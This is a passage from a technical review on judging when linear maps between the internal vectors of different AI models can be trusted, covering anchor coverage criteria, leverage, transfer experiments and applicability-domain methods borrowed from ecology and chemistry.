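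*Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning* (Shoham and Avron, 2021) starts from V-optimal design, which minimises the average noise variance over a stated distribution of new states. Apart from the constant term, this means minimising the sum of the eigenvalues of (XᵀX)⁻¹T. The criterion becomes unreliable when there are fewer anchors than dimensions and the pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. For new states with variance 1 in every direction, the criterion is 50.25 for the six anchors. Moving the two anchors on the third axis to the origin lowers it to 0.25, so minimising it would select anchors that carry no information about the third direction.

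Shoham and Avron add a term for bias, which measures how much of the new states' variation the fit leaves out. Because this term depends on the unknown slopes, they replace it with an upper bound and let the user set the balance between bias and noise. According to their analysis, bias dominates when there are far fewer anchors than dimensions, and noise dominates when the two counts are nearly equal. For a map fitted to 300 anchors in 4,096 dimensions, a design that only reduces noise therefore targets the smaller source of error.

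Another weakness of optimal designs is that they tend to avoid the middle of the pool. If the pool is the interval from −1 to 1, the optimal design for a straight line puts half the anchors at each end. If the target is x², its value is 1 at every anchor, so the fitted line is flat at 1. The line is wrong by 1 at the centre, where leverage is lowest. Evenly spread anchors would reduce that error to ⅓ and show that a line does not fit the target.

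### Why S passes every measure

The next table compares these measures with the error in the curved target coordinate, x₁x₂, when the anchors have no noise.

| State | Leverage | Cook's rule | Coverage score (λ = 0.1) | Variance ratio | Error in x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.23 | passes | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Q | 1.29 | fails | 0.99 | 6.8 | 0 |
| R | 50.2 | fails | 0.17 | 300 | 0 |
| S | 0.37 | passes | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.81 |

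S has the largest error of the four, but no measure flags it. All the measures assume that the true relation is affine, in which case the slopes along the two axes determine the prediction at every combination of x₁ and x₂. The anchors determine both slopes very well, but the slopes do not capture the product x₁x₂. The guarantee for the variance ratio therefore fails at S, where the error is 0.81, because it bounds the error by a multiple of the map's error at the anchors, which is zero.

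Work on covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outputs does not, separates the two issues. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) assumes that the linear model is correct, so only the slopes need to be estimated. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) drops that assumption and defines an approximation error, the gap between the true relation and the best linear fit over the new inputs. That fit depends on the inputs. For example, the best linear approximation to x₁x₂ is zero everywhere when fitted over the six anchors, but has a steep slope when fitted over a cluster of states around S.

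Leverage can account for curvature if the model includes it, as Conn and colleagues show with one explanatory variable and a wide gap between the observations. When the model is a straight line, Cook's rule rejects only values beyond the ends of the data. With a squared term, it can also reject values inside the gap, because the data don't determine the fitted curve well there.

The same step works in the six-anchor example. If x₁x₂ is added as a fourth source coordinate, its value is 0 for every anchor, 0.25 for P and 0.81 for S. P and S now lie partly outside the anchors' span, so their coverage scores fall from 0.99 to 0.93 for P and 0.83 for S. The scores of Q and R stay the same.

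That repair relied on knowing which term to add. In a source space of 4,096 dimensions, there are about 8.4 million squares and products of two coordinates. If all of them were added, any realistic set of anchors would leave most combinations of these terms undetermined, so nearly every new state would appear uncovered.

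## Evidence from maps fitted between real models

The guarantees behind spectral coverage assume an affine relation between the two spaces, so only experiments can show how useful they are for real models. Armstrong and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took 11 language models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs. They then refitted each map on different anchors and compared the results.

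### Carrying a tool through the map

Most of their scores measure how well a map carries a tool, meaning a direction built in the source space from labelled examples, rather than how well it predicts whole target vectors. Two of the tools are used to read information out of a model's vectors.

The correctness direction ranks the answers to a multiple-choice question. For each of 50 questions with known answers, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the wrong answers from the vector of the right one, then averaged the 50 differences. They mapped the result into the target space and used it to score answers to new questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC, a set of school science questions. The sentiment probe is the difference between the average vectors of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. Both tools require labels only in the source space, and the anchors are unlabeled.

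For the correctness direction, the measure of success is

recovery = (carried − zero-shot)/(own − zero-shot)

"Carried" is the accuracy with the carried direction, "own" is the accuracy with a direction built inside the target model, and "zero-shot" is the accuracy when the target model picks its most probable answer. The table also gives the average coverage score, which is the share of the tool's length that remains after ridge shrinkage. For sentiment, it gives the carried probe's accuracy minus that of the target's own probe, in percentage points.

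| Anchors | ARC: score | ARC: recovery | TruthfulQA: score | TruthfulQA: recovery | Sentiment: score | Sentiment: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 school maths problems | 0.31 | −65% | 0.32 | 15% | 0.30 | −32.0 |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 0.58 | 16% | 0.64 | 77% | 0.63 | −7.8 |
| Ordinary questions and a few task texts | 0.65 | 43% | 0.77 | 90% | 0.67 | −4.1 |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 0.77 | 73% | 0.73 | 82% | 0.87 | −0.9 |
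| Ordinary questions and the full set of task texts | 0.83 | 88% | 0.93 | 98% | 0.90 | +0.2 |

The full set of task texts was either the answer options to 200 ARC and 200 TruthfulQA questions or 256 film reviews. "A few" means the options to ten questions per dataset, or ten reviews. Each figure is the average of five runs, each with new random draws of the tool's examples and the anchors. For a third tool, which steers a model towards refusing requests, using the full set raised recovery from 54% to 102%.

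Zero-shot accuracy on ARC averages about 57%, and the target models' own directions reach about 79%, so a recovery of 16% means an accuracy of roughly 60%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 95% interval for this recovery, from −23% to 46%, includes zero. As a control, Armstrong and colleagues applied the same map to random source directions. These directions had a recovery of −149% on ARC, which is about the level of guessing, and −3% on TruthfulQA, where zero-shot accuracy is much lower.

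### Why 600 ARC questions were not enough

The 5,400 ordinary questions came from nine domains, and 600 of them were from ARC itself. These anchors were questions without answers, whereas the correctness direction compares the vectors of a question followed by different answers. The question contributes largely the same thing to the vectors for right and wrong answers, so most of its contribution cancels in the subtraction. The subtraction leaves the variation between answers, which the anchors hardly contained. Judging coverage by topic would therefore have wrongly suggested that the map would do well on ARC.

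The other anchor sets support this explanation and show that the kind of anchor mattered more than the number. Adding answer options from two other collections of exam questions, OpenBookQA and MMLU, raised ARC recovery to 73% without any new ARC text. In a single run, using the task's own answer options without the 5,400 ordinary questions gave 87% recovery on ARC and 99% on TruthfulQA.

When there were few task texts, recovery also depended on which ones were drawn. With ten questions per dataset, average ARC recovery ranged from 14% to 65% across the five runs. Some of this spread must come from the tool's examples, which also changed from run to run.

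### How closely recovery follows the coverage score

For each tool in the table, ranking the five anchor sets by average score gives the same order as ranking them by recovery or gap. Across all individual runs, the rank correlation between score and outcome was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment (1 means identical order). The map's R² on the tool's own examples had slightly lower correlations with outcome (0.67, 0.67 and 0.41), even though computing it requires the examples' target vectors.

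Ridge leverage was a weaker predictor, with correlations of −0.40, −0.50 and −0.36. The negative sign is expected because high leverage means poor coverage. The correlations are probably weaker partly because Armstrong and colleagues averaged the leverage of the individual examples. That average includes everything the examples have in common, but subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes this shared part from the tool.

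These correlations come from over 11,000 runs, but the runs share 11 models and a small number of anchor sets, so they provide much less evidence than 11,000 independent runs would. The scores also have no common threshold across datasets. Recovery was 77% on TruthfulQA at an average score of 0.64, but 43% on ARC at 0.65.

When the anchor set is fixed, the score mostly does not separate good model pairs from bad ones. The correlation across pairs was at most 0.27 in absolute value for TruthfulQA and sentiment. The theory predicts this, because the unknown factor κ in the error bound differs between pairs. ARC with the full set of task texts was an exception. The correlation there was 0.71, because larger source models both covered the tool better and transferred it better. Every source model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more in that setting, but the two smallest recovered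 between −25% and 89%. The small models' vectors may lack information that the task needs and that no choice of anchors can supply.

The score is therefore useful for choosing between anchor sets for a given pair, but not for deciding whether the pair is good enough. To assess the pair, Armstrong and colleagues replaced one of the target model's internal vectors with the map's prediction and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. Pairs with smaller changes tended to have higher recovery, with correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA.

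### Negative R² on a domain left out

Armstrong and colleagues also measured the error in whole vectors. At middle depth, a map fitted on 600 texts from each of the nine domains had an average R² of 0.47 on new texts from those domains. When they left one domain out of the fit, R² on that domain averaged −0.62, which is worse than always guessing the domain's mean vector. Maps fitted on a single domain had an R² of 0.48 on new texts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight.

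A negative R² does not mean that the map has learned nothing about the new domain. Let V be the average squared distance of the domain's target vectors from their own mean. The map's errors have an average, m, and they vary around it with total variance S. Then

R² = 1 − (S + ‖m‖²)/V

If a map gets every difference between two texts right but puts the whole domain in the wrong place, S is 0, but R² can still be very negative. An R² of −0.62 could arise if S/V were 0.53, which would give an R² of 0.47 without an offset, and the offset m were about as long as the domain's typical spread, √V.

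A control suggests that such offsets are large in this data. A map fitted to shuffled pairs, which learns little except the overall mean target vector, had an R² of −1.44. This implies that guessing the mean of the other eight domains would score about −1.8 on the ninth. The leave-one-out map did considerably better, at −0.62, so some of the relation carried over to the new domain, but not enough to predict vectors accurately.

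### Maps that held up on other data

Three other studies report good transfer to data unlike the anchors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on the vectors of one embedding model, then applied them to vectors translated from another. They fitted the maps either on unrelated text (Wikipedia and film reviews) or on that text plus 128 examples from the task. The ranges cover three pairs of models.

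| Task | Unrelated text only | With 128 task texts | Target model's own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 71–86% | 88–89% | 92–93% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 54–80% | 94–97% | 99% |
| TREC (question types) | 58–66% | 81–87% | 95–97% |
| MNLI (relations between sentences) | 45–64% | 49–73% | 62–78% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task. In their main example, AG News, they report that maps fitted on unrelated text scored 79–87%, but one of their three model pairs reached only 71%. Maps fitted on AG News training texts scored about 92% for the same pairs.

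AG News is the favourable case. On TREC and DBpedia, maps fitted on unrelated text lost 19 to 46 percentage points, and a few relevant anchors recovered most of the loss. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues found. The loss on DBpedia occurred even though its texts and some of the anchors came from Wikipedia, which is a reason not to judge coverage by source. Telling DBpedia's 14 categories apart may depend on finer distinctions than telling AG News's four topics apart.

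In the second study, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) fitted orthogonal maps between models that embed images and captions in one space. A map fitted on photographs of pets (Oxford-Pets) also worked on images of everyday objects (Caltech-101), and vice versa. Classification accuracy with the transferred map was often close to the accuracy with a map fitted on the new collection.

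The test was easier to pass partly because Gupta and colleagues kept the rotation but recomputed the means in both spaces from the new collection. This removes the offset m, which may account for much of the negative R² in the leave-one-out fits. Recomputing the means also requires target vectors from the new collection, so the map did not transfer entirely without new anchors.

Second, one of Gupta and colleagues' main accuracy figures compares mapped images with mapped captions. Rotations preserve angles, so without the re-centring, even a random rotation would give exactly the source model's accuracy. Comparing mapped images with the target model's own captions does test the map, and they report that these results stayed strong too.

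Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no paired anchors in the third study, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, trains small neural networks on a million vectors from each of two models, with each model's vectors computed from different texts. They trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, then tested on tweets and medical records. The average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.67 to 0.90 on tweets and 0.66 to 0.91 on medical records. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the change of domain barely affected the maps' accuracy.

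### Does the outcome measured explain the difference?

The same experiments by Jha and colleagues also measured how often the correct target vector was the nearest one to the translated vector. For translation from a model called GTR to one called E5, the results were:

| Test texts | Average cosine similarity | Correct vector ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training texts | 0.83 | 84% |
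| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

The matching test was easier for tweets because it had only 800 candidates instead of 8,192. On medical records, cosine similarity hardly changed while matching accuracy collapsed, probably because medical records resemble one another, so a prediction near the middle of their vectors is fairly close to each one. A baseline that almost never ranked the right vector first also reached a cosine similarity of 0.83 for this pair on the original kind of text. For some other pairs, matching on medical records stayed perfect.

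Cosine similarity can stay high even when a map mixes up the texts within a domain, as long as it places the domain correctly. If the map misplaces the domain, R² can be negative even though the texts are well separated. A constant offset does not affect a probe or a difference of means, so either can still work under a map with poor R².

Sadeghi and Becker's maps seem to be an example. Their Llama-to-Gemma map had an R² of only 0.26 on TruthfulQA. Yet probes for truthfulness and sentiment, carried between three models through maps fitted on neutral text, kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. The choice of outcome to measure therefore explains a good part of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it, because Armstrong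 and colleagues' tools also ignore offsets and still needed the right anchors on ARC.

### Does the layer explain it?

Gorbett and Jana propose that linear maps work only near a model's output. They mapped vectors from several depths of one language model into another and used the second model's output layer to produce text. Accuracy on exam questions was zero at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth. It rose to 67% at the second-to-last layer and 70% at the last when they mapped from a Qwen model to a Llama model.

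This test probably provides little evidence about middle layers, because an output layer is trained on vectors from the end of the network. If the mapped vectors skipped the target's remaining layers, as the description suggests, even a perfect map would have produced nonsense.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a linear map to take states from the middle of GPT-2 small to the middle of GPT-2 medium, then ran the remaining layers of GPT-2 medium. The error in next-word prediction was 11% higher than GPT-2 medium's and about equal to GPT-2 small's, so a linear map can work in the middle of a network.

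Armstrong and colleagues found that vectors were easier to predict at earlier layers. R² for the nine-domain map fell from 0.62 at a quarter of the depth to 0.34 at the last layer. Coverage was still necessary at later layers, since leaving a domain out gave an R² of −0.62 at middle depth, −0.55 at three quarters of the depth and −0.59 at the last layer.

### What an orthogonal constraint can replace

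Gupta and colleagues, unlike the others, fit maps that allow only rotations and reflections. They report that photographs from 10 to 15 of the 37 pet breeds worked nearly as well as photographs from all 37. Those 10 to 15 breeds still provide about 800 to 1,200 images, at least as many as the source model's 768 dimensions.

A rotation needs fewer anchors than a linear map fitted by least squares, and its larger advantage is in directions along which the anchors vary little. The number of free parameters does not explain the difference, since in 512 dimensions a rotation still has 130,816, about half the 262,144 of a general linear map.

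Suppose the true relation is a rotation, and the noise at each anchor has standard deviation s in every target coordinate. The least-squares slope along the principal direction vᵢ then has an error of s/σᵢ in each target coordinate. A fitted rotation cannot get the length wrong. It can only tilt vᵢ towards some other direction vⱼ, and then vⱼ must tilt by the same angle to stay perpendicular. Anchors that vary along vⱼ therefore help to determine the tilt, and for small noise its error is

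s/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

A strong direction thus helps to fix the position of a weak one. In the six-anchor example, σ² is 0.02 along the third axis and 8 along the other two. If the relation were a rotation, least squares would have an error of 7.1s in each coordinate of the third slope. The orthogonal map's tilt error towards each of the other axes would be 0.35s, which is 20 times smaller.

Restricting the map to a rotation or reflection helps even when the anchors miss a direction. If the two anchors on the third axis move to the origin, the anchors no longer determine where least squares maps that axis. A rotation or reflection must still map it to the one line perpendicular to the images of the other two axes, so only the sign is unknown.

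This advantage disappears when many directions are missing. With 300 anchors in 4,096 dimensions, 3,797 directions are undetermined, and the anchors don't determine how the rotation arranges them among themselves. The fitted orthogonal map sends the part of a new state in those directions to an arbitrary place, usually almost at right angles to the correct one, so the error is about √2 times the length of that part. Least squares predicts zero for the same part, so its error equals the part's length, which is smaller than the orthogonal map's vector error.

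Gupta and colleagues' theory has the same limit. If the images lie in a flat subspace, a map fitted to them fixes only the part of each caption's vector that lies in that subspace. They prove that classification can still succeed if the margin between classes within the subspace is more than twice the largest interference from outside it.

If the true relation stretches some directions more than others, an orthogonal map will have some error however many anchors are used. Suppose the relation triples distances along the third axis in the example. R should then be three units from the mean, but the orthogonal map places it one unit away, while least squares with noiseless anchors places it exactly. At a noise level of s = 0.01, the orthogonal map has a smaller error at R than least squares only if the true stretch factor is between about 0.88 and 1.12. Unequal stretching may explain why Rubab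 and colleagues found least squares better for one pair of face-recognition models.

The orthogonal constraint seems to suit the relation between the embedding spaces of Gupta and colleagues' models. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks fitted the images better than the orthogonal map did, but gave worse classification with mapped captions. The results for cosine similarity between captions are less clear, because the orthogonal map does better in the main text and the flexible maps do better in an appendix. Captions occupy a separate region of these spaces, which images alone cover poorly, and the orthogonal constraint made up for at least some of that poor coverage.

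### What replaces pairs in vec2vec

Because vec2vec has no paired embeddings to learn from, it relies entirely on constraints. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and translations that this network can recognise are penalised. Other penalties apply when translating a vector there and back doesn't return the original, or when translation changes the dot products between the vectors of different texts.

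For one pair of models, the complete method ranked the correct vector first for 91% of texts. Removing any one of the penalty on dot products, the penalty on the round trip and the comparison of the shared internal vectors reduced this to 0%. Keeping all the penalties but not tuning their settings also gave 0%. The method is therefore fragile, and the experiment does not prove that every one of these parts is necessary.

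Fitting a map with these constraints also took far more data than fitting one with paired anchors usually does. Jha and colleagues held the number of target vectors at a million and varied the number of source vectors. Matching was 1% accurate with 10,000 source vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with 500,000. As the medical records showed, a map fitted without paired anchors can still fail in regions that its training data cover poorly.

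### Which criteria researchers have tested on translation maps

The evidence is uneven, and most of the criteria have a record only in other fields.

| Criterion | Tests on translation maps | Tests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage score | Recovery of carried tools, by Armstrong and colleagues | None known |
| Leverage | The same runs, in ridge form | Estimates of animal numbers, among others |
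| Covering radius and nearest-anchor distance | Only as rules for choosing anchors, as in ERA | Image classifiers and models of atomic forces |
| Effective rank | None known | Synthetic training images |
| Convex-hull membership | None known | Image classifiers and models of atomic forces |

Even the coverage score has been tested only on tools, which are averages over many texts, and not on the translated vectors of single new states. Averaging removes much of the noise that affects single states, so the results for tools may not hold for them.

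Armstrong and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of their models' vectors at 18 to 24. With 12,800 Gaussian anchors, the triangle-inequality bound based on the covering radius stops being informative at roughly 13 directions, which is fewer. Nearest-anchor distance might still rank new states correctly. Sadeghi and Becker's map would be convenient for testing this, since its errors on Wikipedia, Yelp and TruthfulQA texts are already known and every criterion could be computed from the source vectors.

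## Cases on which the criteria disagree or all fail

The criteria rest on different assumptions, so they can rank the same states differently. The next table lists their values for the four new states in the six-anchor example. It omits effective rank, which depends only on the anchors and is therefore the same for all four states.

| State | Convex hull | Nearest-anchor distance | Leverage | Coverage score (λ = 0.1) | Main source of error |
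|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (0.5, 0.5, 0) | inside | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.99 | curvature (0.25) |
| Q (3, 0, 0) | outside | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0.99 | anchor noise, barely magnified |
| R (0, 0, 1) | outside | 0.90 | 50.2 | 0.17 | anchor noise, magnified sevenfold (with ridge, mostly shrinkage) |
| S (0.9, 0.9, 0) | inside | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.99 | curvature (0.81) |

Leverage and the coverage score both single out R. The hull test rejects both R and Q, although the prediction at Q is only slightly noisier than a single anchor. Only nearest-anchor distance ranks S worst, but it also ranks Q as riskier than R. No column ranks both R and S as riskier than both P and Q.

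Used together, a limit of 2 on leverage excludes R and a limit of 1.1 on distance excludes S. But 1.1 is easy to choose once the errors are known, and it would exclude S needlessly if the true relation were straight.

The correct ranking also depends on the noise. If the noise at each anchor has a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical least-squares error in the curved coordinate is 0.81 at S, 0.25 at P, 0.07 at R and 0.01 at Q. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the typical error is 1.42 at R, 0.82 at S, 0.27 at P and 0.23 at Q. The error at R exceeds the error at S when the standard deviation is above about 0.11. The source vectors contain no information about the noise, so no criterion computed from them alone can always rank R and S correctly.

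### Rare states disappear in averages

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 messages, and in ten of them the writer describes a medical emergency. A random sample of 100 anchors will contain one of the ten on average, but the chance that it contains none is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

Bringing this chance below 5% takes about 260 random anchors. A single emergency message may not be enough, because one anchor can determine the map along only one direction and such messages may differ from the rest along several. The chance of getting three or more emergency messages among 100 random anchors is about 7%.

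Averages over the pool can hide the gap. If 990 states were like P and ten were like R, the average coverage score would be 0.98, compared with 0.99 for P alone, and the average nearest-anchor distance would be 0.72. The average leverage would be 0.73, well under the cut-off of 1.33 (twice the anchors' average), even though the ten states like R would each have a leverage of 50.

Average error can be just as misleading. When Chivukula and colleagues searched SciFact with translated queries, search quality, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.05 on average but by more than 0.6 for eight of the 247 queries.

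A few uncovered states can sharply raise the covering radius or the largest variance ratio, but a high value does not show whether those states are emergency messages or corrupted files. Computing every criterion separately for each group that matters, and reporting the group's size beside it, is therefore better. For example, the variance ratio for emergency messages uses a matrix T computed from those messages alone.

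Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups are poorly covered. Bartley and colleagues suggest applying several cut-offs and then fitting a classification tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input variables, to find out what the states beyond the cut-off have in common.

### Which outliers deserve an anchor

Farthest-point selection will pick some of the emergency messages early if they lie far from everything else in the pool. For the same reason, it will pick empty documents, garbled text and pages in the wrong language.

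The percentile rule that Chivukula and colleagues suggest instead would skip the most isolated inputs even when they matter. If the ten emergency messages are the most distant inputs in the pool, a rule that always adds the input at the 95th percentile of distance will keep skipping them.

An engineer cannot tell from the source vectors which outliers are worth an anchor, so someone has to read or label the documents. After that, it is enough to reserve ten of the 100 anchors for the emergency messages and choose the other 90 by any method. If there are many more anchors than dimensions, cutting the general anchors from 100 to 90 raises the noise variance for ordinary states by only about 11%.

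A lone anchor also gives a new state less support than the distance between them suggests. If an anchor is far from all the others, least squares nearly reproduces its target vector, noise included, and carries that noise into predictions for new states nearby. Nearest-anchor distance doesn't reflect this problem, because it is the same whether a new state is close to one isolated anchor or equally close to 20.

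Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, tested a measure that separates the two cases: the number of training points within a fixed distance of the new state. They simulated an environmental variable across Europe, so that its true value was known everywhere, and fitted a model to its values at 100 places. They then used this count and the distance to the nearest training point, each separately, to predict how large the model's errors would be. With randomly placed training points, the predicted and true errors agreed with an R² of 0.57 for nearest-point distance and 0.74 for the count. With training points in ten clusters, the figures were 0.40 and 0.71. The count did clearly better in both arrangements, though the test used a single simulated variable.

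### Rare states with no known example

If the pool contains no emergency messages, no selection rule can add one to the anchors. It is also impossible to measure how well the anchors cover such messages, because the criteria require the messages' source vectors.

A state's absence from the pool is weak evidence that it will not occur. A kind of message that makes up 0.3% of future inputs has a 5% chance of being absent from a random pool of 1,000 messages, but it would appear about 3,000 times in a million uses.

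The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX still limits the leverage of any state at a given distance from the anchors' mean, but that limit is far above the actual leverage of most states. The engineer could also write artificial emergency messages, but the criteria would then measure coverage of those messages, and real ones may lie elsewhere.

When a real example arrives, software can compute its leverage or coverage score before anyone relies on the prediction. If the score suggests the prediction is unreliable and the target model is available, the software can run the input through that model instead of translating it.

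Chivukula and colleagues built a system of this kind, but it uses a small trained network instead of a geometric criterion. The network predicts which queries the source and target models will treat differently, and the system sends the worst fifth to the target model. On SciFact, the network selected three of the eight worst failures. Choosing the same number of queries at random would miss all eight 15.9% of the time.

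The network selected 20.5% of the 195 failures of this size on ArguAna and 9.6% of the 52 on FiQA. Random selection would find about 20% on average, so the network did not help on the two collections with the most failures.

### States that the source model does not distinguish

Some models convert text to lower case before processing it. To such a model, "Ask US staff" and "ask us staff" are the same input, so both have the same source vector x. A target model that keeps capital letters can give them different target vectors, y₁ and y₂. If these are a distance D apart, then for any map M

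‖M(x) − y₁‖ + ‖M(x) − y₂‖ ≥ D

At least one of the two predictions is therefore wrong by D/2 or more, whatever the fitting method and however many anchors there are.

The rarer text usually gets the larger error. Suppose that 99% of the texts with source vector x have target y₁ and 1% have target y₂, at distance D from y₁. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.99y₁ + 0.01y₂, which is off by 0.01D for the common texts and 0.99D for the rare ones.

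No criterion computed from source vectors can detect this, because it has the same value for both texts. Making the rare text an anchor would even make coverage look perfect, since the nearest-anchor distance would be zero and the state would be in the hull. The anchors' target vectors can expose the problem only if the anchors include both kinds of text. The sign is a pair of anchors that are very close in the source space and far apart in the target space.

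Chivukula and colleagues list such lost distinctions as a limit on maps from a smaller space to a larger one. But a model that discards capital letters loses the distinction between upper and lower case even if its vectors have more dimensions than the target model's.

A more common problem may be a distinction that the source model represents only faintly. In the six-anchor example, the states (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0.04) are both inside the hull, 1.00 from the nearest anchor, with leverages of 0.29 and 0.37 and coverage scores of 0.99. But their difference lies along the weak third axis, so the ridge map with λ = 0.1 keeps only 17% of it. If the true slope along that axis is steep, the two target vectors can be far apart while the predictions are close together.

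This failure can be detected by computing the coverage score of the difference between the two states, which is 0.17 even though each state scores 0.99. When a map has to keep two kinds of state apart, the score should therefore be computed for the difference between them. In a real example, the anchors covered ARC's questions but not the differences between its answers.

### The area of applicability in environmental mapping

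Every criterion except hull membership gives a number, so someone has to decide which values are acceptable. Ecologists face the same decision when they use a model to predict something across a continent from measurements at a few hundred places.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose marking out an *area of applicability*, the region in which the model's cross-validation error holds on average. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts, called folds, and predicts each fold with a model fitted to the others. Their method has three steps:

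1. Scale the input variables to equal variance, and weight each by its importance in the fitted model.
2. For every training point, find the distance to the nearest training point in a different fold, and divide it by the average distance between training points.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. A new place is outside the area of applicability if its own value is higher.

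They chose the 95th percentile from 972 simulations, which combined 81 artificial variables, four sample sizes from 25 to 100, and three random draws of each sample. With this threshold, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. In one simulation they describe in detail, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The correlation between the distance measure and the error was 0.71 with the importance weights and 0.62 without them.

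These results are somewhat optimistic because Meyer and Pebesma used the same simulations to choose the percentile and to check it. Their artificial variables were also exact functions of the model's inputs, so the simulations didn't include noise or missing information. They expect a weaker relation in harder tasks. The threshold rule has since changed, and Schumacher and colleagues use the largest value left after removing outliers, which they define as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile.

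The choice of folds affects both the threshold and the error estimate. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma used 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021, because nearly every point had close neighbours in the other folds. Leaving out whole clusters raised the error to 0.039 and raised the threshold, which made the area of applicability considerably larger. The true error was 0.024 inside the smaller area and 0.043 inside the larger one. Both estimates were therefore close to the true error, but the random-fold estimate applied only very close to the training points.

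The effect can be large in real data too. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, modelled the number of plant species across South America. R² was 0.71 with random folds but fell to 0.47 when they chose the folds so that test points were about as far from the training points as the places to be mapped are.

The same mistake is easy to make with translation maps. Sadeghi and Becker's anchors include each Wikipedia sentence both whole and cut in half. Random folds would often separate the two versions, which would make the map look better on new sentences than it is.

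### A comparison of criteria from chemistry

Chemists have compared more of these criteria directly. They use models to predict a compound's properties from its structure, and call the range of compounds for which a model is reliable its *applicability domain*. In 2004 the OECD made a defined domain one of its five principles for validating such models.

Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, examined two neural networks that predict how strongly a chemical builds up in living things. Each had five input variables and 378 training compounds. One test set had 95 compounds from the same collection as the training data, and the other had 108 from a different collection.

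The first number in each cell of the next table is the share of test compounds that the criterion excluded. The second is the root-mean-square error for the excluded compounds minus that for the rest, on a scale where 1 means a factor of ten. A useful criterion should give a clearly positive difference.

| Criterion | Model 2, same collection | Model 2, different collection | Model 5, same collection | Model 5, different collection |
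|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 23%, −0.05 | 29%, +0.37 | 17%, +0.05 | 19%, +0.05 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the mean | 6%, −0.17 | 5%, +0.16 | 5%, −0.33 | 6%, −0.28 |
| Average distance to five nearest compounds | 7%, +0.03 | 10%, +0.94 | 2%, +0.53 | 7%, +0.31 |
| Density of training compounds | 31%, +0.16 | 43%, +0.37 | 29%, +0.06 | 44%, +0.46 |

The nearest-neighbour row uses city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences along each axis. Some of the published differences for ordinary distance are inconsistent with the published accuracies.

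Mahalanobis distance, which ranks compounds exactly as leverage does, did worst. In three of the four tests, the networks predicted the compounds it excluded better than the rest. This is only weak evidence against leverage for translation maps, because the networks are not linear and the link between leverage and noise does not hold for them. The hull excluded many compounds, but in three tests the prediction errors for these compounds hardly differed from those for the rest.

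Nearest-neighbour distance and density gave positive differences in all four tests. However, the nearest-neighbour results come from only two to 11 excluded compounds per test and depend on the threshold. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of the training compounds' own values. Setting it at twice the average value changes the first difference in the nearest-neighbour row from +0.03 to −0.04. Density excluded far more than the 5% that a 95th percentile suggests, probably because each training compound, unlike a new one, counts towards the density at its own position.

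They conclude that no criterion is good enough for every case and advise looking at several. Chemists still have no standard method, according to *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid disruption. About 37% of those models had no explicitly defined domain.

### Setting a threshold for a translation map

The engineer must first decide what counts as a failure. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) use four alternative definitions of a reliable prediction for models of materials: the material is chemically similar to the training data, the prediction's own error is small, the average error of a group of test points is small, or the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate for such a group. A single error can be small by luck, which is a reason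 to judge groups. For a translation map, the engineer must also decide whether a constant offset matters, since it can greatly lower R² without making a probe perform worse.

The engineer then needs several kinds of input with known target vectors. The engineer leaves out one kind at a time, for example all the reviews or all the medical questions, and uses only the rest to fit the map and choose λ. The engineer then records each criterion and the error for every text in the omitted group. Plotting error against each criterion shows which criterion, if any, predicts large errors, and at what value the error becomes unacceptable.

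Meyer, Milà and colleagues extend the range of such a plot by repeating the cross-validation with folds made from clusters of similar inputs. They start with three large clusters, which place the test points far from the training data, and shrink the folds to single points to include shorter distances.

The last step is to test the chosen threshold on a group that was not used to choose it, because the relation between the criterion and the error can change from one kind of text to another. A related method, conformal prediction, has the same weakness. It takes, say, the 95th percentile of the errors on held-out data as the margin of error for every new prediction, and Grasselli and colleagues point out that this margin may no longer be valid when new inputs differ substantially from the held-out ones.

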